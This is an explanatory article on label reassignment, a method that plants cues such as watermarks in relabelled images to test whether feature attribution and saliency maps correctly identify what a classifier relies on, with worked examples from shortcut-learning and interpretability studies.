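# Label reassignment: making a planted cue the only information that predicts the label

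## Why researchers plant cues and change labels

Label reassignment is a technique for testing methods that explain what neural networks do. Researchers take photographs, scans or texts, replace the labels with new ones (often drawn at random), and insert a planted cue that matches the new label, such as a watermark or a particular word. The rest of the input is called the natural content. If the random labels leave the natural content useless for prediction, a network that predicts them well must be using the cue. Researchers can then check whether an explanation method applied to that network identifies the cue.

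### Classifiers and the shortcuts they learn

The networks in these experiments are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an X-ray, and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". The label with the highest score is its prediction. The rule for scoring labels comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its predictions fit the labels on a large set of examples. Since a network can fit those examples by memorising them, developers set other examples aside before training and measure accuracy only on those. This held-out test accuracy is the standard evidence that a network has learned something general.

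High held-out accuracy can hide a network's reliance on a quirk of its dataset, because developers usually split one collection at random and the held-out examples share the quirks of the training examples. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, imagine a cancer detector trained on images from a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre sees far more cancer, and it also prints a small timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. A network can then predict cancer rather well from the corner alone. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the held-out images carry the same timestamps in the same proportions. The network's errors become apparent at a third hospital that stamps all its images, or none.

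Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always in the other two corners. The network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, number of white pixels or position, and testing it on pictures made the same way could not show which it used. It had learned position, which became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes and its performance fell to chance.

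Real medical data also contain cues that predict the label, such as which hospital an X-ray came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking the images only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on held-out images from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

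Zech and colleagues then resampled the data to keep the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With a rate of 5% at each, a network scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the held-out score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are rough because those images include only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the opposite changes are hard to explain unless the network was detecting which hospital an image came from.

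A network can identify the hospital from many parts of an image. Radiology technicians place a metal token on the patient, which appears in the corner of the image, and the tokens differ between sites. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it relied heavily on the token. But on NIH images, nearly three quarters of the patches were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would probably not have stopped a network from doing so.

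The problem persists with newer equipment. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied scanners that fire laser pulses into tissue and record the resulting ultrasound. A network could tell two scanners of the same model apart without error from the traces they left, even after the researchers had corrected the artefacts they could find. When health status was correlated with the scanner in the training data, a classifier for arterial disease did well only on test data with the same correlation.

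### Why nobody can check an attribution map on ordinary data

A developer who suspects the timestamp can remove it from an image and see whether the prediction changes. This works for artefacts somebody has thought of, but a network might pick up something people can't perceive, such as the resolution of an image, as Serena Booth, one of the researchers behind the timestamp example, points out in MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*

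Developers use feature attribution to look for artefacts that nobody has thought of. An attribution method takes a trained network and one input, and scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word) by its importance to the prediction. For an image, the scores form a second image, called a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have higher scores. If the top-left corner is bright, a developer inspects that corner of the original image for an artefact.

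The methods compute scores differently. The simplest computes a gradient, which is how fast the output would change if one altered a pixel very slightly. Another, SHAP, uses game theory, treating the features as players and dividing the prediction among them. Each score describes a mathematical property of the network, and Zhou and colleagues think that calling this property "importance" needs justification. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that most attribution scores can be read as the effect of intervening on a feature only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

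So researchers need to check saliency maps. But to judge whether a map is right, they must already know what the network uses, which is what the map is supposed to show them.

Experts can say whether an attribution map looks right to them, but their approval doesn't establish what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. When a radiologist approves a map because it highlights the tumour, that is evidence that the map is plausible. The network may still have used the timestamp, with a faulty attribution method highlighting the tumour instead. A map that highlights a seemingly empty corner may also be correct, even if it looks wrong to the radiologist.

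Measuring whether people work better with an explanation also fails to show whether the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

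Checking a saliency map against careful annotations has the same problem as relying on an expert's glance. Many image collections come with boxes or outlines around the objects, and researchers often score a map by how much of it falls inside them. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) note in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that these annotations record where the object is, but the classifier may not be using the object. If it relies on the surroundings instead, a faithful map will score badly.

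Other tests don't rely on human judgement. In a deletion test, researchers remove the highest-scoring parts of an image first and measure how quickly the network's confidence falls. A fast fall counts in the attribution map's favour. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, applied this test to seven attribution methods on breast MRI scans. In the malignant case they show, every method that explains a specific class highlighted the lesion, so all of them looked fine by eye. In the deletion test, however, the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.336 for the two best of these methods and above 0.41 for the others, compared with 0.512 for deleting patches in random order.

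That result is weak reassurance, because the deletion test has problems of its own. When Poolpol and colleagues painted the deleted patches black instead of blocking them inside the network, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and random order scored 0.355. They suspect that images with blacked-out patches are so unlike the training images that the network's reaction is poor evidence about the map. Zhou and colleagues also raise a logical problem. If a network answers "cancer" when it finds either of two marks, and an image contains both, deleting one leaves the answer unchanged. The test then counts that mark as irrelevant, although the network uses it. The same uncertainty applies to explanations of language models, where *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem.

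### Two kinds of ground truth

None of these tests has a ground truth, a known correct answer to check the explanation against. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish two meanings of the term in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. Ground truth about the data concerns which features are responsible for the label. Ground truth about the model concerns which features influence the trained network's prediction, whether or not the network has learned the right relationship. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) made a similar distinction for SHAP-style scores in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and argued that the choice between the two should depend on the application. Finding out whether a cancer detector relies on timestamps requires ground truth about the model.

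In the timestamp example, anyone could establish by counting that tumour tissue and the timestamp both go with the label, but they couldn't tell from this whether a given network uses the tissue, the timestamp or some mixture. Researchers can arrange the data however they like, but they don't have the same control over what training produces. The central question is therefore when facts about the data are enough to establish what the model uses.

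Some researchers measure directly how much a model relies on each part of an image. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues build on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds assembled from separate parts such as beaks, wings and tails. They delete a part, run the network again and take the drop in its output as the part's true importance. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to the network. The problem of the two marks returns if either of two parts is enough for the answer, because deleting only one may barely change the output. The method also requires images from which parts can be deleted cleanly, which photographs don't allow.

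Other researchers accept inferring what a model uses from how its data was built, and try to make that inference reliable. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so the paper treats it as reasonable to assume that the network bases its decision on the shape. This design gives fairly convincing evidence that the network does not use the background, but weaker evidence about which part of a square it uses.

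### The recipe on four images

Zhou and colleagues wanted to keep natural images and still be able to make the inference. Their procedure has two steps. In a toy collection of four X-rays, for example, two (A and B) show cancer and two (C and D) do not. The researchers first discard these labels and give each image a new one by coin toss, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. They then stamp a watermark on every image whose new label is 1.

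| Image | Original label | Coin | New label | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cancer | heads | 1 | yes |
| B | cancer | tails | 0 | no |
| C | no cancer | heads | 1 | yes |
| D | no cancer | tails | 0 | no |

Coin flips would seldom split four images this evenly, but over thousands of images the split comes close to even. Diagnosing every image correctly no longer helps a radiologist guess the new labels, because one cancer case is labeled 1 and the other 0. Anyone who looks for the watermark gets all four right. The drawback is that predicting these labels has no clinical use.

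Concluding that a network trained on such images uses the watermark involves three separate statements, each of which needs its own support.

*The cue predicts the label perfectly.* The stamping guarantees this, even without coin flips. If the researchers had kept the original labels and stamped A and B, the watermark would match "cancer" every time, but a network could still predict the label from the tumours instead.

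*Nothing else predicts the label.* The coin toss ensures this for the process that generates the labels, but not for any small set of images. A and C may happen to be slightly darker than B and D, and a network could use that difference, or memorise all four images, to reproduce the labels without using the watermark. Neither method helps on new images with new coin tosses, so the relevant measure is accuracy on held-out images that went through the same two steps.

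*The network relies on the cue.* This means that changing the cue, with everything else in the image fixed, changes the network's output. No arrangement of the data can guarantee reliance, because training may fail or the watermark may be too faint for the network to detect. Held-out accuracy reveals such a failure, since a network that doesn't use the watermark can only guess, and on average it will be right half the time. Guessing has a one in sixteen chance of producing a perfect score on four held-out images, but on a few hundred the chance is negligible.

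## Dogs on bamboo, birds on sky: a perfect cue with the labels left alone

Random labels have no practical use, so researchers might prefer to keep the true ones. They could plant a cue that predicts the true label perfectly and expect the network to rely on it as the easiest way to predict the label. Three papers published between 2017 and 2020 tried versions of this. Zhou and colleagues criticised two of these designs in 2021 and introduced label reassignment to avoid their weakness.

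### The experiment with dogs and birds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked whether attribution methods can expose a network that relies on backgrounds. They took about 5,000 photographs of dogs and 5,000 of birds from collections that include an outline of each animal. They cut the animals out, pasted every dog onto a bamboo forest and every bird onto a sky, and kept the original labels, "dog" and "bird".

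To check that the network had learned the backgrounds, they tested it on backgrounds with no animals. It answered "dog" for bamboo and "bird" for sky 97% of the time, the same accuracy as on images with animals. They concluded that the network was using the background, so a correct saliency map should highlight the background, not the animal.

They turned this expectation into two reference maps, called ground-truth masks. One gives all the importance to the background. The other weights that mask by an attribution map of the empty background, since a network may not use every patch of bamboo equally. They compared both masks with the maps from 15 attribution methods, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. A random map scored about 0.000003.

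Against the weighted mask, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. Against the plain mask, 13 scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Adebayo and colleagues took both sets of scores as evidence that the methods identify the background. This is hard to accept because VarGrad had the highest score on the weighted mask (0.98) and almost the lowest on the plain one (0.075). The weighted mask is partly an attribution map, so a method can score well on it by highlighting the same places with and without the animal, whether or not the network uses those places.

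They also asked 54 people to judge dog-breed classifiers from their saliency maps. On a five-point scale for recommending a classifier for sale, the median rating was 2 or 3 for a network trained with planted backgrounds and 3 or 4 for a normal one, depending on the attribution method. Most participants noticed that the maps for the planted-background network highlighted something unexpected, but they didn't firmly reject the network.

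### A sufficient cue need not be the only one

Zhou and colleagues repeated the training and also tested the network on the animals alone, on the backgrounds alone and on both together. They report that a network trained on this data can reach high accuracy in all three cases, but they give no figures. If so, scoring a map against the plain mask penalizes it for highlighting the dog, which the network may well be using.

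A network that can classify an image from the background alone may still use the animal. Suppose a toy network adds up points and answers "dog" if the total is positive and "bird" if it is negative. A dog adds points and a bird subtracts the same number. Likewise, a bamboo forest adds points and a sky subtracts the same number. The table shows four such networks, which differ only in how many points they give to the animal and the background.

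| Points for the animal | Points for the background | Empty bamboo | Dog on plain grey | Dog on bamboo | Dog on sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | dog | guess | dog | bird |
| 2 | 3 | dog | dog | dog | bird |
| 3 | 2 | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| 3 | 0 | guess | dog | dog | dog |

All four networks classify every training image correctly, so the training data give no reason to expect one over another. Testing on empty backgrounds rules out only the network that gives the background no points, and testing on animals alone rules out only the one that gives the animal no points. The remaining two behave differently only when the animal and the background conflict. A faithful saliency map should favour the background for one and the animal for the other.

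Real networks can come close to this arithmetic. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) studied Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and found that a network's scores for a whole image are roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and for the background. When the background had matched the bird in every training image, the network still classified birds on plain grey with 94% accuracy in the harder of the two classes. On complete images, its accuracy fell to 38.4% for the worst combination of bird and background, because a conflicting background often outweighed the bird. Earlier training on ImageNet, a large, general photograph collection, had probably helped the network to recognise birds.

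Networks trained on other data with a perfect cue followed the cue alone. Kirichenko and colleagues also made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. Both halves predicted the label perfectly during training. When the halves disagreed at test time, the network followed the digit, and its accuracy in the worst group was 0%. Networks trained with a perfect cue and true labels therefore relied on the cue partly in one case and entirely in the other, and only tests on the trained networks revealed which.

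Failure on the background alone is equally weak evidence that a network doesn't rely on the background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and separated the objects from their backgrounds. Networks trained only on the backgrounds reached 40–50% accuracy, where guessing gives 11.1%, so the backgrounds were informative. One network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored only 11.9% on backgrounds alone, but backgrounds still affected its answers when an object was present. Its accuracy was 79.7% when objects were pasted onto backgrounds from the right class and 67.8% when the backgrounds came from random classes.

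Researchers still use these partial images as a diagnostic. On a sample of 1,000 Waterbirds test images, *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a model's average accuracy as 84.7% with the full image, 84.1% with the background removed and 61.3% with the bird removed. Removing the background barely changed the average, but it raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 70.5% to 78.1%, so the background had been misleading the model on some of those images.

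### The outline of the missing animal

The plain mask has another flaw, which would remain even if the network ignored every pixel of the animal. A dog cut out of a bamboo forest leaves a dog-shaped gap, and the pixels around that gap belong to the background. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network could recognise the dog from this contour. A map that highlighted the contour would then match the mask even though the network was using the dog's shape, so a good match doesn't prove that the network ignored the dog. This flaw doesn't affect the 97% result, because the empty backgrounds had no gaps.

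Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out the same problem mathematically for deletion tests in which researchers remove pixels and then retrain the network. Let C be the class, M the shape of the removed area, and x′ the image after something has filled that area. The mutual information I(A; B) measures, in bits, how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Then

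I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information the altered image gives about the class. The first term on the right, which the test is meant to measure, is the information the remaining pixels give about the class when the shape is already known. The second term is the information the shape gives by itself. The last is what the shape would add if the altered image were already known.

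If researchers paint the removed pixels in a colour that occurs nowhere else, anyone can read the shape off the altered image. The last term is then zero, and the information in the shape counts in full. With equal numbers of dogs and birds, the class carries one bit of information. If the shape always distinguishes a dog from a bird, I(C; M) is also one bit, and anyone can tell the class from the altered image even if all the remaining pixels are blank.

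Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by filling the gap with noisy estimates of the missing pixels, which make the gap's shape hard to recover. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies their test because it reduces this leak.

### Ten objects in ten scenes

A year before the dog-and-bird experiment, Yang and Kim (2019) made a more modest claim in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They tried to show that a feature matters more to one network than to another, without establishing how important it is to either. Their dataset, BAM, contains 10 kinds of object pasted into 10 kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each pair and 100,000 in all. Since every object appears equally often in every scene, the object does not predict the scene.

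They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the object network scored 93.1% and the scene network 9.8%, about chance. When they removed the objects instead, the object network fell to 9.7% and the scene network scored 95.5%. A good attribution method should therefore give the object a higher attribution score in the object network than in the scene network.

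In a second set of experiments, all the networks name scenes. Yang and Kim made a dog a perfect cue for bamboo forests by pasting it into every image of that scene and into none of the other nine scenes. The trained network recognised 97% of bamboo forests with the dog and 78% without it. They then repeated the training with dogs in two scenes, then three, up to all ten, expecting the dog to matter less each time.

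Zhou and colleagues object that the scene labels are still correct, so a network could ignore the dog no matter how well the dog predicts the scene. The network trained with dogs only in bamboo forests evidently used the dog, since removing it lowered accuracy by 19 points. But the network still recognised most bamboo forests without a dog, so the dog was far from its only evidence.

The rest of the series shows that a network's reliance on a cue can be only loosely related to how well the cue predicts the label. A dog identifies the scene with certainty when only one scene contains dogs, but leaves a one-in-six guess when six scenes do. Yet removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points across that whole range, and by almost nothing once seven or more scenes contained dogs. Ranking these networks by how well the dog predicts the scene would therefore give a poor ground truth for most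 of the series.

Zhou and colleagues also doubt the accuracy tests because the altered images, like images with blacked-out patches in deletion tests, may be too unfamiliar for a failure to mean much. This is a fair worry about objects on grey, although the object network handled those images well. It is less of a worry when the dog is removed, because that just restores the original photograph, but the network had never seen a bamboo forest without a dog in training.

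Even when we can be confident which of two networks relies more on the dog, comparing them is a limited test. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count BAM's reliance on comparisons between models as a weakness, because it doesn't measure how good an explanation of a single model is. An attribution method could give the dog far too much importance in both networks and still pass, as long as it gave more in the network that relies on the dog more.

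### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

The earliest of the three designs used written captions. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which measures the importance of a whole concept, such as stripes, rather than of single pixels. TCAV uses example images to find a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the concept. It then computes the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction would raise the class's score.

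The TCAV paper tested its method on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written on it. With no noise, the caption always named the true class, which made it a perfect cue. At a noise level of 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word instead. The paper trained four networks at different noise levels and tested each on photographs without captions. It inferred that a network had been using the image if its accuracy stayed high, and the caption if its accuracy fell.

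For cabs, accuracy without captions stayed high at every noise level, even for the network trained on captions that were always correct. For cucumbers, it rose as the noise increased. TCAV's scores followed the same pattern, which Kim and colleagues took as support for the method. The cab result shows that a network may learn to classify images without relying on a cue, even when the cue predicts the label perfectly.

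Their stronger conclusion, that the networks relied more on the picture of the cab than on the caption, doesn't follow from this test. Accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough, just as accuracy on empty bamboo shows that the background is. A network could be accurate with either the picture or the caption alone and still follow the caption whenever the two disagreed. Kim and colleagues were careful to call their answer an "approximated ground truth".

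The approximation matters for Kim and colleagues' other result. They showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. For the cab network trained without noise, people tended to rate the caption as more important. Kim and colleagues counted this as wrong, but it may have been right. The failure is more convincing for the network trained on entirely random captions. Those captions could not have helped it to recognise a cab, yet people saw no clear difference in importance between the picture and the caption.

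Writing "cucumber" on an image of a cab would have directly tested the network's reliance on captions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues later used this kind of test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), adding the cue to images the network had assigned to another class. Zhou and colleagues changed the labels instead.

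## Bird photographs with random labels: what high accuracy proves

In the designs with dogs, scenes and captions, a network could ignore the planted cue and still classify many images correctly. Zhou and colleagues removed that option by assigning new labels at random to photographs of birds. They tested five kinds of cue.

### The photographs and the artifacts

Zhou and colleagues wanted to imitate a case where a network seems superhumanly good at a hard task until somebody discovers that it relies on an artifact of data collection. For the hard task, they chose telling apart bird species that look alike. They ran a ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers, on the existing CUB-200-2011 collection of bird photographs and picked the four pairs of species that it confused most often, including the common tern and Forster's tern. They then downloaded 1,200 new photographs of each species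 from Flickr.

They set aside 100 photographs of each species for validation (checking progress during training) and 100 for the final test, which left 1,000 for training. Each network had to distinguish two species, so it trained on 2,000 photographs and was tested on 200. The networks were also ResNet-34s and started from random weights.

The five cues resemble artifacts that could get into a dataset by accident.

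| Artifact | Change to the photograph | Possible accidental cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring | Blurs everything outside a central circle | Camera motion, artistic editing |
| Brightness | Dims a central circle, most strongly in the middle | Time of day, artificial light |
| Hue | Shifts the colours within a stripe | Errors in converting colour formats |
| Noise | Gives some pixels within a stripe random colours | Lossy compression, lost data |
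| Watermark | Adds "IMG" and four random digits inside a rectangle | A photographer's or organisation's mark |

Each artifact has an adjustable size and strength. The watermark appears at a random position within its rectangle, and its digits carry no information about the label.

### The best possible score without the cue

Zhou and colleagues describe the relabelling with a reassignment matrix, R. In a task with K classes, R is a K-by-K table whose entry R(i, j) is the probability that an example of original class i receives the new label j. Each row adds up to 1. Here is an invented example with three species.

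| Original species | New label A | New label B | New label C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A network that ignores the cue can use only the natural content of the photograph. Even if it recognises every species perfectly, its best answer for a photograph of species A is "A", which is right 60% of the time. For a photograph of species C, any answer is right a third of the time.

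A network that is unsure of the species can do no better. Let P(i | x) be the probability that photograph x shows species i, given everything visible in it. The new label depends only on the original species and a random draw, so

P(new label is j | x) = P(1 | x) R(1, j) + … + P(K | x) R(K, j)

The right side is a weighted average of entries in R, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. This holds for every photograph and answer, so the expected accuracy over all photographs cannot exceed the largest entry either. Zhou and colleagues call this limit p*, the content-only ceiling.

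In the example, p* is 0.6. With equal numbers of each species, recognizing every species perfectly gives an accuracy of only about 51%, the average of the largest entries in the three rows. Using p* as the ceiling is therefore cautious, because a network that reliably scored 58% would be using the cue but would still fall below the ceiling.

With two classes, each photograph keeps its original label with probability r, the preservation rate, and otherwise gets the other label. The entries of R are r and 1 − r, and p* is the larger of the two. A perfect bird expert who ignores the cue scores 90% at r = 0.9 but 50% at r = 0.5, the same as random guessing.

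Next, Zhou and colleagues edit each photograph according to its new label. A second matrix gives the probability of each edit for each label, and one permitted edit is to do nothing. In the bird experiments, they add the artifact to every photograph labeled positive and to none labeled negative.

### From high accuracy to reliance on the cue

Suppose that adding or removing the artifact never changes a network's answer. The network's answers then depend only on the natural content of the photographs. Given that content, no answer matches the new label with a probability above p*, so the network's expected accuracy is at most p*. If a network's expected accuracy is higher than p*, adding or removing the artifact must therefore change its answer on at least some photographs.

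This argument works for any type of network and any training method. It also avoids the problem of unfamiliar test images, because the relabelled test photographs come from the same process as the training photographs.

Once researchers know that a network uses the artifact, they can say where a saliency map should be bright. Zhou and colleagues define the effective region of an edit as the set of pixels that it changes. They show that scoring a map only against the region of the edit its image received can penalize a correct map. In their example, positive images have a watermark on the top edge, and negative images have one on the bottom edge. A network can label every image correctly by using only the top edge and outputting "negative" when there is no watermark there. A correct map for a negative image would then highlight the empty top edge, but the score would check the bottom edge.

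Zhou and colleagues therefore use the joint effective region, which contains every pixel that any of the possible edits could change. In the example, it includes both edges. In the bird experiments, it is the area of the single artifact, even in photographs without the artifact. For a watermark, it is the whole rectangle where the text could have appeared. They note that earlier evaluations, including the one with dogs on bamboo, often checked only the region edited for the class in question and could therefore reject correct maps.

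The joint region shows where the useful information is, but not which part of it a network uses. In the example with two edges, a network that uses only the top edge and one that uses only the bottom edge both score 100%. An attribution map that highlighted the edge the network doesn't use would still fall entirely inside the joint region, so it would pass.

### Could 190 out of 200 be luck?

The ceiling applies to expected accuracy, and a network may do better than that on a particular test set by luck. Zhou and colleagues limit this possibility with the binomial distribution. If a network that ignores the cue takes a test with N photographs, its chance of getting at least n right is no more than

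the sum, for k from n to N, of C(N, k) (p*)^k (1 − p*)^(N − k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs out of N.

The chance of getting at least 190 of 200 answers right without using the cue is about 1.5 × 10^−44 at r = 0.5, so luck is not a plausible explanation. At r = 0.9 the chance is 0.0081, or 1 in 124. Researchers often train many networks, which makes it more likely that one will score this high by luck. If 100 networks ignored the cue, recognised the species perfectly and each took a freshly relabelled test at r = 0.9, the chance that at least one would get 190 or more right is about 56%.

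The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the network for its test score. Researchers who save many versions during training and report the one with the best test score are more likely to get a high score by luck. At r = 0.5, no realistic number of versions would make this matter, but at r = 0.9 a few dozen would.

### How often the network follows the cue

A score above the ceiling proves that the network uses the cue on some photographs. The design also supports a stronger conclusion about how many photographs, though Zhou and colleagues do not draw it.

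In a two-class task with r of at least 0.5, each test photograph can appear with or without the artifact. If the network predicts "positive" with the artifact and "negative" without it, it follows the cue on that photograph and will be right whichever label the photograph receives. If it predicts the same class for both versions, it will be right with probability at most r. If it reverses the cue, predicting "negative" with the artifact and "positive" without it, it will always be wrong.

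Let q be the share of photographs on which the network follows the cue, and p its expected accuracy. Then

p ≤ q + (1 − q) r

and therefore

q ≥ (p − r) / (1 − r)

The table applies this to an expected accuracy of 95% and adds the chance of getting 190 out of 200 by luck.

| Preservation rate r | Chance of 190 or more by luck | Smallest share q at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 × 10^−44 | 90% |
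| 0.7 | 5.6 × 10^−19 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 × 10^−9 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.0081 | 50% |

At r = 0.9, a network with 95% accuracy could ignore the watermark on half of the photographs and identify the species instead. Keeping more of the original labels makes the task more natural, but a given accuracy then proves less about how much the network uses the watermark.

These shares treat 95% as the expected accuracy, but a test with 200 photographs only estimates it. The usual 95% confidence interval for 190 correct answers out of 200 runs from about 91% to 98%. If the true accuracy is 91%, the smallest possible q is 82% at r = 0.5 and about 10% at r = 0.9.

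At r = 0.5 the result is even more precise, because the design amounts to a randomised experiment. A coin toss decides which photographs get the artifact, much as a coin toss might decide which patients in a trial get a drug. The marked and unmarked groups therefore differ only by chance in species, lighting and everything else. Any systematic difference in the network's answers is an effect of the artifact. When the network gives both versions the same answer, it is right exactly half the time on average, so

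q − w = 2p − 1

where w is the share of photographs on which it reverses the cue. An expected accuracy of 95% makes the difference 90 percentage points, and q must lie between 90% and 95%.

At r = 0.9 the marked photographs are mostly of one species, so comparing marked with unmarked photographs mixes the effect of the artifact with the effect of the bird. Researchers could still make the comparison within a species, since chance decides which of its photographs get the artifact. But with 100 test photographs per species, the smaller group in each species would contain only about ten.

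Anyone who has the network and the photographs can measure q directly by running both versions of each photograph through the network. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, ran a similar test on photographs of skin lesions. They kept the true labels and put a colourful patch on every benign image in the training set. The trained network classified 99% of validation images correctly when the benign ones had patches, but only 2% when the malignant ones had them instead, so its answers must have followed the patch on at least about 97% of the images. This test works with any labels. The bound on q is useful when a paper with random labels reports only accuracy.

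### Why training accuracy proves nothing

All of this depends on testing the network on new photographs, because a network can memorise even random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and trained several networks on it. One, a version of Inception, reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures and 9.78% on the test pictures, where guessing gives 10%. On ImageNet, with about a million pictures and random labels from 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.2% training accuracy.

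The ImageNet network would have passed a 95% threshold without any cue to find. The bird networks had much less to memorise, with only 2,000 photographs and two labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels for n examples of d numbers each. For the bird photographs, that is about 155,000 parameters. A ResNet-34 has about 21 million, although the proof concerns a simpler kind of network.

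A network can also learn a rule and memorise labels at the same time. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed data in which a rule determines most of the labels and the rest are random. They found that a network with enough spare capacity can learn the rule and memorise the exceptions. A bird network could likewise detect the clearest watermarks and memorise the labels of the other photographs. Its training accuracy would be perfect, and only the test would show how much of that accuracy came from the watermark.

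High confidence is no substitute for test accuracy. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks on the same random CIFAR-10 labels, each from different starting weights. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training pictures. On new pictures, they grew more confident during training but also disagreed more with one another, and their accuracy stayed near chance. The argument therefore depends on high accuracy, although Yilun Zhou applied it to any model with "really high confidence" in an interview with MIT News.

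### Why some networks fell short

In the first experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks at r = 0.5, each with a randomly chosen pair of species and type of artifact. Only about 70% scored above 95% on the test, even though the artifact predicted the label perfectly in every case. A network therefore won't necessarily learn a perfect cue well.

Some artifacts may have been hard to see. For example, bird photographs often already have a blurred background, so blurring it further may leave little trace. Memorisation may also have contributed. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) studied a simple model with one feature that is quick to learn but sometimes misleading, and another that is slower to learn but reliable. When the model could not memorise individual examples, it eventually learned the reliable feature. When it could memorise the exceptions,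 its training error fell to zero, and there was no error left to push it to learn that feature.

Attri and Guth found that, as training sets grew, the number of passes through the data needed to reach 95% training accuracy levelled off at about 10 for true labels and 35 for random ones. Networks therefore learn real patterns faster than they memorise random labels. A network will probably learn an obvious watermark before it has memorised much, but it may memorise most of the 2,000 photographs before it learns a faint one.

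Zhou and colleagues compared saliency maps only for networks that reached high accuracy. This was the right choice, because a map that doesn't highlight the artifact is no evidence against the attribution method if the network doesn't use the artifact. However, the results therefore cover only artifacts that the networks learned well.

### Copies and file formats

The argument also depends on how researchers prepare the data. Near-identical photographs could be a problem, since a photographer may upload several shots of the same bird. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined seven popular collections and found that all of them had images shared between the training and test sets. Identical images usually made up less than 3%, and near-identical ones as much as 7%.

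Such copies can raise test accuracy considerably when they have the same label. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) studied collections of malware files converted into images. Networks were more accurate on test images with a near-duplicate in the training set than on other test images, by about 22 percentage points in one collection, 16 in another and 2 in a third.

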